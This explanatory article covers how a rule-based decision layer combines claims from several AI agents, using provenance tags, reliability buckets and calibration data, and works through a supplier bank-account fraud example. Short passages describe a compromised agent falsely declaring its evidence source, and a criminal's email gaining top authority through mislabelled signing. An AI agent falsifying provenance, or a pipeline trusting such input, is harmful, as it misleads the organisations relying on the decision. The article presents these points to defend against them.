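# Combining the outputs of several AI agents with fixed rules, confidence and provenance tags

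## What a final decision layer does

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines an AI agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The agent runs a search or queries a database, takes in the result, and continues until it has an answer. A multi-agent system is several such agents working together. When several agents examine the same case, their answers may differ, but the organisation that runs them can usually act on only one. A final decision layer takes all the answers and returns either a single decision or an explicit refusal to choose, known as abstention. The layer does not need to contain a language model. It can apply fixed rules that consider how often answers of each sort turn out to be right and where the evidence behind each answer came from.

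For example, a company's accounts department might get an email in which a long-standing supplier asks for future payments to go to a new bank account. The request may be genuine, or it may be business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals often break into a real email account and use it to redirect transfers, as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) describes in *Business Email Compromise* (2024). IC3 put the losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. The company gives the case to four agents. Agents A, B and C read the correspondence with the supplier, and each returns "genuine". Agent D looks the account up in a register and returns a mismatch. The final decision layer must use these results to decide whether the next payment should go to the new account.

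### Why one case goes to several agents

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as a single agent for equivalent tasks. According to the guide, the extra tokens tend to be worthwhile when material from one subtask may clutter the model's context and spoil its work on another, when subtasks can run side by side to cover more ground, or when a specialised agent with a few tools may do better than a generalist with dozens. Otherwise, a single agent is usually the better choice. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that a better prompt for one agent gave the same results.

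Researchers disagree about how much splitting up the work helps. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five multi-agent designs equal budgets of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat the others unless its use of its context had degraded past a certain point. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, trace much of the disagreement to what each side holds constant. They cite a theorem by Ao and colleagues that, without new signals from outside, no network of agents can beat one central decision maker with access to the same information. But the theorem places no limit on that decision maker's capacity, and real models often get worse as their context fills. On a ledger reconciliation task, Anchan and Sen predicted that a chain of fresh agents would overtake a single agent at about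 ten steps. They tested 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the chain won each time.

Under the theorem, agent D differs from the other agents in the supplier case because it adds a fact from a register that none of them has consulted. A, B and C all read the same correspondence, which one agent could have read once. Three readings may still expose a slip in one of them, but Anchan and Sen show that repeated attempts help less the more they fail together.

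A system that uses several agents needs a way to combine their answers. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) built a rule-based layer for memory that several agents share. They list what goes wrong without one: the last answer to arrive overwrites a correct earlier one, early facts get lost in a long context, and a claim that agents repeat often enough starts to pass for one backed by evidence. They argue that a stronger model would not fix these failures, because each comes from a missing rule.

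Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) accordingly advises developers to design the combining step before they build the parallel agents, and suggests a majority vote, averaged confidence scores or deference to the most specialised agent. A three-to-one majority vote would send the supplier's money to the new account, whereas deferring to the agent with the register would block the payment. Little research on training teams of agents addresses this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists two methods for the combining step, both of which have a language model write a summary. The survey calls this technique "lossy and uncalibrated" and reports finding no method that explicitly models how uncertain the agents' claims are.

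### Claims, provenance, confidence and conflict

A claim is one agent's stated value for one question, together with the data attached to that value. For example, Agent A's claim is "genuine" for the question of whether the new account belongs to the supplier. Two claims conflict when they give incompatible values for the same question. Agent D's mismatch amounts to "not genuine", so it conflicts with the claims of A, B and C.

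W3C, the body that sets web standards, defines provenance in *PROV-Overview* (2013) as information about the things, activities and people that produced a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality and trustworthiness. A provenance tag identifies the source, agent and processing steps behind a single claim. It can show what influenced the claim without showing what supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without supporting any claim. A correct final answer also does not show which evidence it was based on.

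Self-reported confidence is how certain an agent says it is about its own claim, for instance "95% sure". Reliability is how often claims of a given kind prove right, which has to be estimated from past outcomes. The two can differ widely. Jlassi and colleagues keep the self-reported figure for audit and never use it to settle a conflict. Their layer computes its own figure from the type of evidence behind the claim and writes it into a stamped field, which the system fills in after its own check and agents cannot set.

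### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People call an agent system "deterministic" when it applies a repeatable rule, follows a fixed workflow or produces repeatable model outputs. A final decision layer guarantees only that its rule returns the same decision for the same inputs.

A repeatable rule gives the same output whenever the recorded inputs and the version of the rule are the same. The order in which claims arrive can be one of those inputs. When Jlassi and colleagues sent their layer the same writes one after another, it ended in the same state every time. When they sent the writes simultaneously, the layer lost nothing, but the claim it marked as active varied from run to run.

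A fixed workflow runs agents in an order set in advance. Google's *Sequential template workflow agent* documents a component that runs other agents in a listed order. Google calls it deterministic because no AI model controls the order, although the agents themselves may well use models. A company can therefore run the same four agents in the same order and get "genuine" one day and "not genuine" the next from identical documents.

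An auditor can check that the stored claims, put through the same version of the rule, give the decision on file. The decision layer does not make the agents' outputs repeatable, however. An agent given the same question and documents may return a different claim on another run, and the layer may then properly return a different decision.

### From claims to a decision

A complete layer works through seven steps.

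1. It collects the claims on the case.
2. It validates each claim, checking the format and the provenance tag. Jlassi and colleagues reject outright any claim with an unknown field, or with a value in a field reserved for the system.
3. It estimates how reliable each claim is, from the record of similar claims.
4. It groups the claims by source, so that claims resting on the same document stand together.
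5. It combines the claims into a figure for each possible answer, with allowance for the groups.
6. It resolves the case if the evidence favours one answer by a wide enough margin, and otherwise abstains, in which case a person can take over.
7. It records the claims, the rule version, the intermediate figures and the outcome.

A final decision layer has to group claims by source before combining them, because the combined total doesn't show whether several claims came from the same document. Validation has to come before both steps, since a false provenance tag would put a claim in the wrong group. Real systems may leave steps out. The layer of Jlassi and colleagues, for example, does not group claims by source. It compares an incoming claim with one already in memory, and guards against repetition by freezing an entry whose value keeps switching back and forth. If the two claims' scores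 are too close, it keeps the existing claim active and stores the new one as pending.

### Why separate reading from combining?

In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) proposes reading each source separately, requiring the same short record from every reading, and combining the records with an explicit rule. The prevailing design, according to Wu, instead puts every document into one prompt for a capable model, which gives one mechanism two jobs with opposite requirements. Interpreting a document requires capacity, context and room for nuance, while combining interpretations requires fixed arithmetic, results that are comparable from case to case, and the option of returning nothing. Wu writes that when a model does both at once, provenance gets lost, many uninformative sources can outweigh a few decisive ones, and the model gives a conclusion whether or not the evidence supports one.

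Each half can then change without the other. The company can replace agent A with a newer model, or with a clerk, and leave the arithmetic alone. It can also correct the arithmetic and run it again on the stored claims without reopening the emails. Financial firms already work this way in some of their systems. Alex Porcelli describes one firm's system in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures* (QCon AI Boston). An agent gathers information about a customer from bank records and internal notes, and a fixed decision model classifies the risk. The firm's data pipeline also runs millions of evaluations a day through the same kind of model. Porcelli has a commercial interest in the design because his company, Aletyx, builds such systems, and the number of evaluations doesn't show that the decisions are better.

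Some language models can combine agents' outputs themselves under good conditions. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four commercial models thousands of small puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issued three reports apiece. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt disclosed how the reports depended on one another, so the exact probability could be calculated for every puzzle. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without an instruction to count each source once.

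When a source's three reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, which raised their mean squared distance from the exact probability by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error of the rule itself, so both had been very nearly right without the instruction. GPT-6 Luna complied in only 165 of the 744 puzzles, and its error fell by 0.014. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

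A company that uses a model to combine the agents' outputs therefore has to test that model with that prompt, and test again when either changes. A fixed rule can also be wrong, as counting each source once was in these puzzles, but a short program could compute the size of the rule's error before any model ran.

Wu's measurements give the separation modest support. The test involved identifying why business deals had ended as they did from records of conversations. Compared with one joint prompt, reading the sources one at a time, with only earlier ones for context, raised precision (the share of asserted reasons that were correct) from 0.645 to 0.824 but lowered recall (the share of true reasons found) from 0.607 to 0.459. A variant that fell back on the most common reason when it had no other answer tied with the joint prompt at 0.614 on F1, a measure that balances precision and recall.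 The test had 33 cases, too few to rank the methods. It also excluded every case where no reason could be determined, so it does not measure the value of abstaining. Every version combined its readings by a weighted vote with hand-set weights. Wu shows mathematically that such votes drift as the number of sources changes and derives a replacement, but did not test it.

Separation has its own price. A rule that sees only claims will miss a connection that appears when someone reads two documents side by side. Somebody also has to estimate the reliabilities, and to maintain the format of the claims as prompts change. Wu sets out four conditions that make the price worth paying:

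- the number of sources varies enough that cases need a common scale;
- the sources differ enough in reliability for weighting to change decisions;
- the organisation is obliged to show where a conclusion came from;
- a wrong answer costs more than no answer.

Wu recommends the joint prompt when sources are few, similar and uncontested. Two delivery notes that agree on a date, for example, need no decision layer. The supplier's account is a better candidate for one, even with only two sources, because the sources disagree and differ in quality, and a day's delay does less harm than paying a thief.

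### The supplier example in numbers

Suppose that before any agent reports, the company assigns a prior probability of 0.5 that the account is genuine, and that it knows from past cases how often each agent returns the output it has now returned. The figures are illustrative.

| Agent | Returns | When the account is genuine | When it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | "genuine" | 80% of cases | 40% of cases | 2 in favour |
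| D | mismatch | 15% of cases | 75% of cases | 5 against |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a claim is if the proposition is true than if it is false. For agent A that is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2. For agent D it is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2, or 5 to 1 against. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the odds that the account is genuine start at 1:1, agent A's claim alone raises them to 2:1, a probability of about 0.67. This is lower than the 80% in the table because agent A also returns "genuine" for 40% of false accounts.

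Multiplication becomes addition on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Agent A's claim adds ln 2, about 0.69, which converts back to the same probability of 0.67. Agent D's claim, taken alone, would subtract ln 5, about 1.61. The general recipe, as Wu gives it, adds a separate term for each source to the log-odds of the prior, then converts the total back into a probability. The recipe is exact only if the claims are independent once the truth is fixed, meaning that an error by one agent doesn't make an error by another more likely.

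In the supplier case, the agents' claims are not independent. The provenance tags show that A, B and C all relied on the email that announced the new account. If a criminal controls the supplier's mailbox, all three agents have read the criminal's text. For this reason, IC3 advises companies to confirm changed account details through a secondary channel, and only agent D's register resembles one here. Still, A, B and C read the email separately, so their agreement makes a simple misreading less likely. Whether the company should pay depends on whether that agreement should count as three claims, one, or something in between.

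## What each claim must carry

The decision layer can weigh the agreement of A, B and C correctly only if their claims show that all three read the same email. If agent A returned a paragraph of prose, it might not mention the email, and a program could not reliably extract the answer. The designer should therefore define the format of a claim before writing the agents' prompts, and have the layer reject any claim that lacks a required field.

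### Four fields to start with

Wu asks for four fields from every reading of a source: a hypothesis, a reliability bucket, a rationale and provenance. Wu calls the set an evidence tuple.

The hypothesis is the answer the agent commits to. Without this field, agent A might write that the request fits earlier messages although the tone is unusual, which one program could read as "genuine" and another as doubtful. The permitted answers should include "insufficient evidence". Otherwise, an agent that examined the case and couldn't tell would have to guess or leave the field empty, and an empty field could also mean that the agent crashed. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent may hold several plausible hypotheses, the format accepts one, and later steps treat that one as settled. A structured field can also hide doubt about whether a program extracted the right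 value from the agent's text, so the record should keep the original words beside the extracted value.

The reliability bucket puts the claim in an ordered class whose accuracy the company can measure from past cases. Wu builds the buckets from two observable properties: whether the source is long enough to be informative, and whether the reader gave a rationale grounded in it. Wu prefers buckets to a stated probability because self-reported confidence is unreliable. Without the bucket, someone has to choose each claim's weight by hand.

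The rationale is a short explanation that points to the part of the source behind the hypothesis. A reviewer can use it to check why a claim was put in its bucket. But it is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent traces that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory without mentioning it.

A provenance tag records which document an agent read to produce a claim. Without it, someone has to work out the source afterwards, and Wu describes this task as an open research problem.

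### The decision key, and when two values are equal

Agents A and B may give different rationales for the same answer without contradicting each other, so the layer needs a specified part of the record to compare. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, calls that part the decision key. Chejarla's program compares the key in one model's answer with the key in one or two answers obtained by another route, such as a different prompt or model, and ignores the rest of the output. Each key has a type, and each type has its own rule for equality.

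| Type of key | Preparation | Two values count as equal if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | strip units and thousands separators | they differ by no more than a set tolerance |
| Category | ignore case and spaces | they are identical |
| Short text | ignore case, punctuation and articles | they are identical |
| Structured data | sort the fields and normalise the values | they are identical |
| Date | treat a missing month or day as a wildcard | the remaining parts match |

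A wrongly declared type can do real damage. Chejarla's tolerance for numbers is one part in a million, so if a developer declared eight-digit bank account numbers as numbers, the program would treat two customers' accounts, 40000000 and 40000030, as the same one. Account numbers belong under "category" because they are identifiers, even though they consist of digits.

In the supplier case, the key is the answer to "Does this account belong to this supplier?" Its type is category, with the values "genuine", "not genuine" and "insufficient evidence". Agent D returns "mismatch", so the layer needs a written rule that translates this into "not genuine" before it compares anything. The question also has to name the account and the supplier. Otherwise, an agent that checked the supplier's old account could truthfully return "genuine", and the layer would count its claim as support for paying a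 fraudulent account.

A less obvious problem is that partial dates break transitivity, the expectation that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Under the wildcard rule, "2000" matches both "2000-01-01" and "2000-02-02", but those two don't match each other. Tolerances have the same problem. If numbers may differ by 1, then 10.0 matches 10.8 and 10.8 matches 11.6, but 10.0 doesn't match 11.6.

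This matters when a layer sorts claims into groups. Suppose the layer adds each claim to the first group whose first member matches it, and starts a new group if there is no match. Three agents claim "2000", "2000-01-01" and "2000-02-02". If "2000" arrives first, all three claims join one group and the agents appear unanimous. If either full date arrives first, that date wins by two to one.

Chejarla avoids the problem by comparing every check with one fixed answer rather than with the other checks. A layer that receives claims from several agents of equal standing has no fixed answer. It can require every pair within a group to match, and treat "2000" as compatible with both dates without counting it for either. The record should also keep the precision of each value, because the wildcard rule would report agreement between "2000-01-01" and "2000" even if the source gave only the year. The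 rule has passed software tests, but there are no figures for its accuracy because Chejarla's experiments included no dates.

### Describing where a claim came from

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general data model for provenance with three types of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email or a claim. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software. In these terms, agent A carried out a reading, which used the email and generated a claim.

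PROV-DM, W3C's provenance data model, treats derivation as a separate relation, because using one thing while making another doesn't prove that the first went into the second. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. An agent that opened ten emails may likewise have used information from only one. PROV-DM doesn't specify how to establish that a derivation took place.

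In the supplier case, the claims must also record how each agent used its sources. Agent D used the email too, to get the account number it looked up. If the layer grouped claims by any shared source, D would join A, B and C, and the company would lose its only outside evidence. PROV-DM allows each use of an entity to have a role, so D's record can mark the email as the source of the account number and the register as the source of the evidence.

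PROV-DM also defines special kinds of derivation, including revision, quotation and reliance on a primary source. Whether something is a primary source depends on the question. The email is a primary source for what its sender asked the company to do, but not for who owns the account.

Database researchers draw finer distinctions about provenance. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains them with a travel website that has one table of agencies and another of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. BayTours appears in the result because it has a row in the agency table and two boat tours, to Santa Cruz and Monterey.

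- Why-provenance lists the sets of rows that would each be enough to produce the result. For BayTours these are the agency row with the Santa Cruz tour, and the agency row with the Monterey tour.
- How-provenance also describes how the rows combine, in the form of a polynomial. If a is the agency row and s and m are the tours, it is a·s + a·m. Multiplication means that the result needs both rows, and addition means that either route will do.
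- Where-provenance gives the cell from which a value came. The phone number comes from the phone column of the agency row.

A plain list of the three rows would not show that either tour could be removed without changing the result, while the agency row could not. A plain list of the evidence for a claim would hide the same difference. Agent D's mismatch needs both the account number and the register entry. Any one of the claims of A, B and C could support "genuine", but all three depend on the email, so adding more claims that depend on it doesn't protect the company if the email is a forgery.

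The record for each claim needs to identify the source document as well as the location of the passage. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries with identical results can copy the same value from different cells, so their where-provenance can differ. Similarly, agent A might cite the sender's address in an email while agent B cites the signature, but both would still depend on the same email.

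A database can compute all three kinds of provenance exactly because a query is a formula. Nobody can do this for a language model reading an email, so the record has to state how each provenance link was made. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes three main origins. The software that runs the agent records an instrumented link, for example that agent A opened the email. A person or a model adds an inferred link afterwards, for example that the email changed A's answer, which someone could test by running A again without it. The agent itself reports a declared link, such as a citation, and Wang and colleagues regard this type as the weakest.

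A log cannot establish that a source supports a claim, because that requires judging what both mean. For agents that must be audited, the survey recommends logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun agents and on people who judge whether sources support claims. Logging every token would cost more and provide neither. None of the benchmarks the survey catalogues tests a complete chain of provenance. The survey grew from 15 starting works to 71 by following citations, so it may have missed some.

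### Keeping the tag through several hand-offs

Suppose the company adds an agent that summarises the others and reports that "three reviews found the account genuine". If the summary doesn't identify the three claims behind it, the layer may count the summary as a fourth claim. A derivation chain prevents this. The summary lists the claims it is based on, and each of those claims lists its own sources.

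Agents are poor at preserving such information in prose. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built 36 workplace scenarios in which one agent summarised a conversation for the next. The conversations contained phrases that limited how the next agent could use a fact, such as "not confirmed" or "Alex told me this privately". Summaries with no word limit scored about 0.80 on a scale from 0 (every such phrase lost) to 1 (all kept word for word). With a limit of 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, although nearly all the facts needed for the task survived. The researchers were studying leaks of private information, but a decision layer also needs remarks like "not confirmed".

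Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested whether an agent's judgement of its sources is lost when it summarises them. They wrote 100 fictional cases in which several web pages repeated a claim that went back to one weak origin. When they asked GPT-4o, an older model, to classify the sources, it identified the problem in 97 cases. They then had it write a briefing and answer from the briefing alone, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. When they attached the model's own classification to the briefing as a separate field, only 3 did. When the classification was correct, a fixed English sentence worked as well as a field in a data format, because no later step could reword it.

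The answering models also relied on classifications that were wrong. Jiao and colleagues used a deliberately weak model to classify the sources, and the answering models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases where the field was wrong and in none of the 236 where it was right. The original labels also had no option for one real source that other pages repeat, so the researchers added the number of independent sources to the record. For a summary of A, B and C, that number should be one. Every hand-off in the experiment contained a single claim, so the results may not hold for longer reports.

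Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through chains of five agents. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset, and the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next without receiving any new evidence. Some chains used the same model for all five steps, and others used five different models in a fixed order. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the runs passed on only text, and the other half passed on a record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history.

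With text alone, 62.7% of the claims kept their original meaning after five steps by the same model, and 31.3% after five steps by different models. With the record, the figures were 97.0% and 95.7%. The researchers added all the fields and the structured format at once, so it's unclear which part of the record helped.

Cao and Dou also calculated a Provenance Preservation Rate, the share of outputs that passed five checks. Each output had to be in the right format with a claim in it, and its support status, source, evidence and history each had to match what the agent should have passed on.

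| Chain | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | 90.5% | 84.3% | 91.9% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Five different models | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 64.6% | 99.9% |

The 99.9% in the last column is a rate for that step alone. Each output is compared with the information supplied at that step, so an agent can pass after an earlier one has failed. If the researchers scored every chain at every step, the share of tags that survived the whole chain must be between 64.2% and 64.6% for the five different models and between 52% and 84% for the same-model chains. The first range is narrow because almost all the failures happened at step 4. Mistral 7B always ran that step, so the failures may be due to the model or to its position in the chain.

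There is little reason to have a language model copy tags, even though larger models may copy them more faithfully. An agent that summarises other agents' outputs can return its text with the identifiers of the claims it used, and ordinary software can then fetch the original tags and attach them. If the agent leaves out an identifier, the software still has a record of the claims it gave the agent. Treating all of these claims as possible sources will sometimes include too many, but that is safer than counting a summary as new evidence.

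### What agents declare and what the system stamps

A careless or compromised agent could falsely claim that its evidence came from an official register, so the designer must decide who may write each field. In the Conflict Resolution Tracer, the memory layer of Jlassi and colleagues, an agent submits six fields, including the claim's content, a timestamp, the evidence and a self-reported confidence. The system adds six more: an identifier, the time of arrival, a hash of the content, the type and identity of the source, an authority score and a verified confidence. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and any change to the content produces a different code.

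The authority score depends on the type of evidence.

| Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|
| User input attested by the system's gateway | 1.00 |
| Database record | 0.90 |
| Tool output, such as a sensor reading | 0.85 |
| Reference to a document | 0.75 |
| An agent's bare claim | 0.30 |
| Unsigned or unattested evidence | 0.10 |

The Tracer calculates the verified confidence by multiplying this score by the relevance of the evidence. It uses only the highest-ranked item, so an agent gains nothing by adding weaker citations. The rule that settles conflicts later uses the result. The scores are rankings chosen by the designers, so 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four documents are right. The scores also don't distinguish between items of the same type, so a signed contract and a forwarded email both get 0.75.

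The Tracer protects the higher scores with Ed25519 signatures, which the sender creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The Tracer rejects a claim if its signature is invalid, expired or copied from an earlier message, and gives unsigned evidence the lowest score.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key sent this exact content, but not that the content is true. If a criminal writes from the supplier's mailbox, the software that imports the company's email will still validly sign the message. As Jlassi and colleagues acknowledge, a signature also doesn't show that the sender stated the type of evidence honestly. If the import software labelled incoming emails as "user input", the criminal's message would score 1.00 and outrank the register at 0.90. The company can reduce this risk by limiting what each key may sign, so that the email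 software can submit only documents.

The system can also fill in a field with the wrong value, which makes the field little better than having none. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave agents a structured list of who was allowed to see each fact. Private information leaked in 0 of 48 tests with the correct list and in 44 with a deliberately corrupted one.

Few systems offer even the protection of signatures and hashes. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes between systems that only log their records, those that make tampering detectable, and those that have the records formally attested. The descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems it compares mention no signatures, attestation or protection against tampering.

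### The full records of agents A and D

The following records combine these fields for the supplier case, using illustrative details. E1 is the email that announced the new account, and R1 is the register's reply to agent D.

| Field | Who writes it | Agent A | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | system | C1 | C4 |
| Question | system | Does the new account belong to the supplier? | Does the new account belong to the supplier? |
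| Key type and rule version | system | category, version 1 | category, version 1 |
| Original answer | agent | "genuine" | "mismatch" |
| Value compared | system | genuine | not genuine |
| Rationale | agent | The email came from the supplier's usual address. | The register names another account holder. |
| Passage cited | agent | E1, sender line | R1, account-holder field |
| Self-reported confidence | agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
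| Reliability bucket | system | email reading with a grounded rationale | register lookup with a complete reply |
| Sources used, with roles | system | E1: evidence | R1: evidence; E1: account number only |
| Earlier claims used | system | none | none |
| Independent sources | system | 1 | 1 |
| Source type and authority | system | document, 0.75 | database record, 0.90 |
| Agent, model and prompt version | system | A, model 1, prompt 1 | D, model 1, prompt 1 |
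| Arrival time, content hash, signature check | system | present, valid | present, valid |

The records of B and C would differ from A's in the rationale and perhaps the passage cited, but the evidence would still be E1. The records include the model and prompt versions so that the company doesn't apply an old model's track record to a new one, which may be right more or less often.

The records don't contain the likelihood ratios from the supplier example (2 in favour for A and 5 against for D). The layer looks them up using the reliability bucket and the value.

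## Estimating how reliable a claim is

To calculate the likelihood ratios in the supplier example, the company must know how often each agent returns each answer. Agent A reports 95% confidence in "genuine" and agent D reports 90% in its mismatch, so a rule that trusted the more confident agent would pay the new account. Before using reported confidence in place of those frequencies, or giving it any other influence, the company needs to know how often claims made at 95% confidence turn out to be right.

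### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 90% of the claims it makes at 90% confidence are correct. To check this, a company can sort past claims by stated confidence and count the correct ones in each band. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, gives these figures for Claude Fable 5 in its buried-evidence condition:

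| Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59% | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% |
| 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |
| 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Answers that the model gave with about 85% confidence were right only 65% of the time. The two lowest confidence bands contain too few answers to tell us much about accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes such a table as the average gap between stated and observed accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Here it is about 0.10. In the audit's clean condition, the same model's ECE was about 0.05.

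The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calculating it doesn't require grouping answers into confidence bands. Lower is better, and an agent that always said 50% would score 0.25.

Calibrated confidence can still be useless for choosing between claims. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, an agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence does this, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

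### Self-reported confidence in current models

By 2024, researchers had repeatedly found that language models overstated their certainty. Newer models still tend to, but how much they overstate it varies greatly with the task.

Reliability is easiest to estimate for short questions with fixed answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions involving images, and found all eight overconfident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether texts contained unsupported statements.

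Other studies used harder tasks. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents working on olympiad mathematics. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked agents whether a proposed software fix was correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had a model pick open mathematical problems and estimate its chance of solving each one.

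| Model | Task | ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | four-option questions | 0.07 | ffrench-Constant and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | four-option questions | 0.34 | ffrench-Constant and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | questions with images | 0.11 | *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* |
| GPT-6 Sol | finding unsupported statements | 0.16 | *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* |
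| GPT-6 Luna | finding unsupported statements | 0.19 | *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* |
| gpt-oss-120b | olympiad mathematics | 0.28 | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | reviewing a software fix | 0.42 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | predicting success on open problems | 0.51 | Khaitan and colleagues |

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. Its ECE was close to the 0.05 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. In contrast, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was very overconfident. It estimated its chance of solving each of 87 problems at 62% on average, but solved only 9. However, it made these estimates before starting work, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

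The tasks in the table differ, so it can't be used to rank the models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the specialised judging models, while the choice of model accounted for only 15%. A company therefore has to measure calibration on its own cases.

If the stated confidence values are wrong in a consistent way, the company can correct them. Isotonic regression replaces each stated value with the accuracy observed at that value in past cases, while ensuring that a higher stated value never maps to a lower accuracy. On problems not used for fitting, it cut the ECE of gpt-oss-120b from 0.278 to 0.008. AUROC stayed at 0.72 because the correction barely changes the order of the values.

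The correction can't help where the order of the confidence scores is uninformative. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their audit with Gemma 4 31B on two benchmarks, AUROC was 0.54 and 0.44. Choosing the most confident candidate was 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than choosing one at random.

Comparing the stated confidence of different agents is even riskier. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to work out an author's age group. For five of them, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers, but some models were consistently more confident on average than others. The question format also matters, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). Agent A's five-point lead over agent D could come entirely from a difference in prompts.

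### Agreement among repeated samples

The company can run an agent several times and record how often it gives the same answer, instead of asking it how sure it is. In tests of open-weight models, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that this agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence did, but took about ten times as much computation.

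A model can answer a question consistently and still often be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models from the older GPT-4.1 family answered each question 50 times. On 77% of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

Further sampling won't expose what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples. Reasoning before answering may make wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set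 of science questions, the probability of a match rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so majority voting over repeated samples remained about as useful.

Agreement between different models has the same weakness. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether a programming task would succeed. All three gave the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

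In the supplier case, running agent A ten times would show whether its reading of the email is stable, but not whether the email is genuine.

### Reliability buckets

The reliability bucket in each claim's record depends on the source's length and whether the rationale is grounded, not on the agent's assessment of its own reliability. For each bucket, Wu proposes estimating how often agents give a particular answer when the proposition is true and how often they give it when the proposition is false.

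Suppose the company's files contain 98 genuine and 98 false accounts for which agent A gave a grounded reading of an email, and that it returned "genuine" for 79 of the genuine accounts and 39 of the false ones. Wu's method smooths the counts by adding to each group one imaginary case in which the agent gave the answer and one in which it didn't. The rates become 80/100 and 40/100, the 80% and 40% in the supplier example. Agent D's 15% and 75% would come from 14 mismatches among 98 genuine accounts and 74 among 98 false ones.

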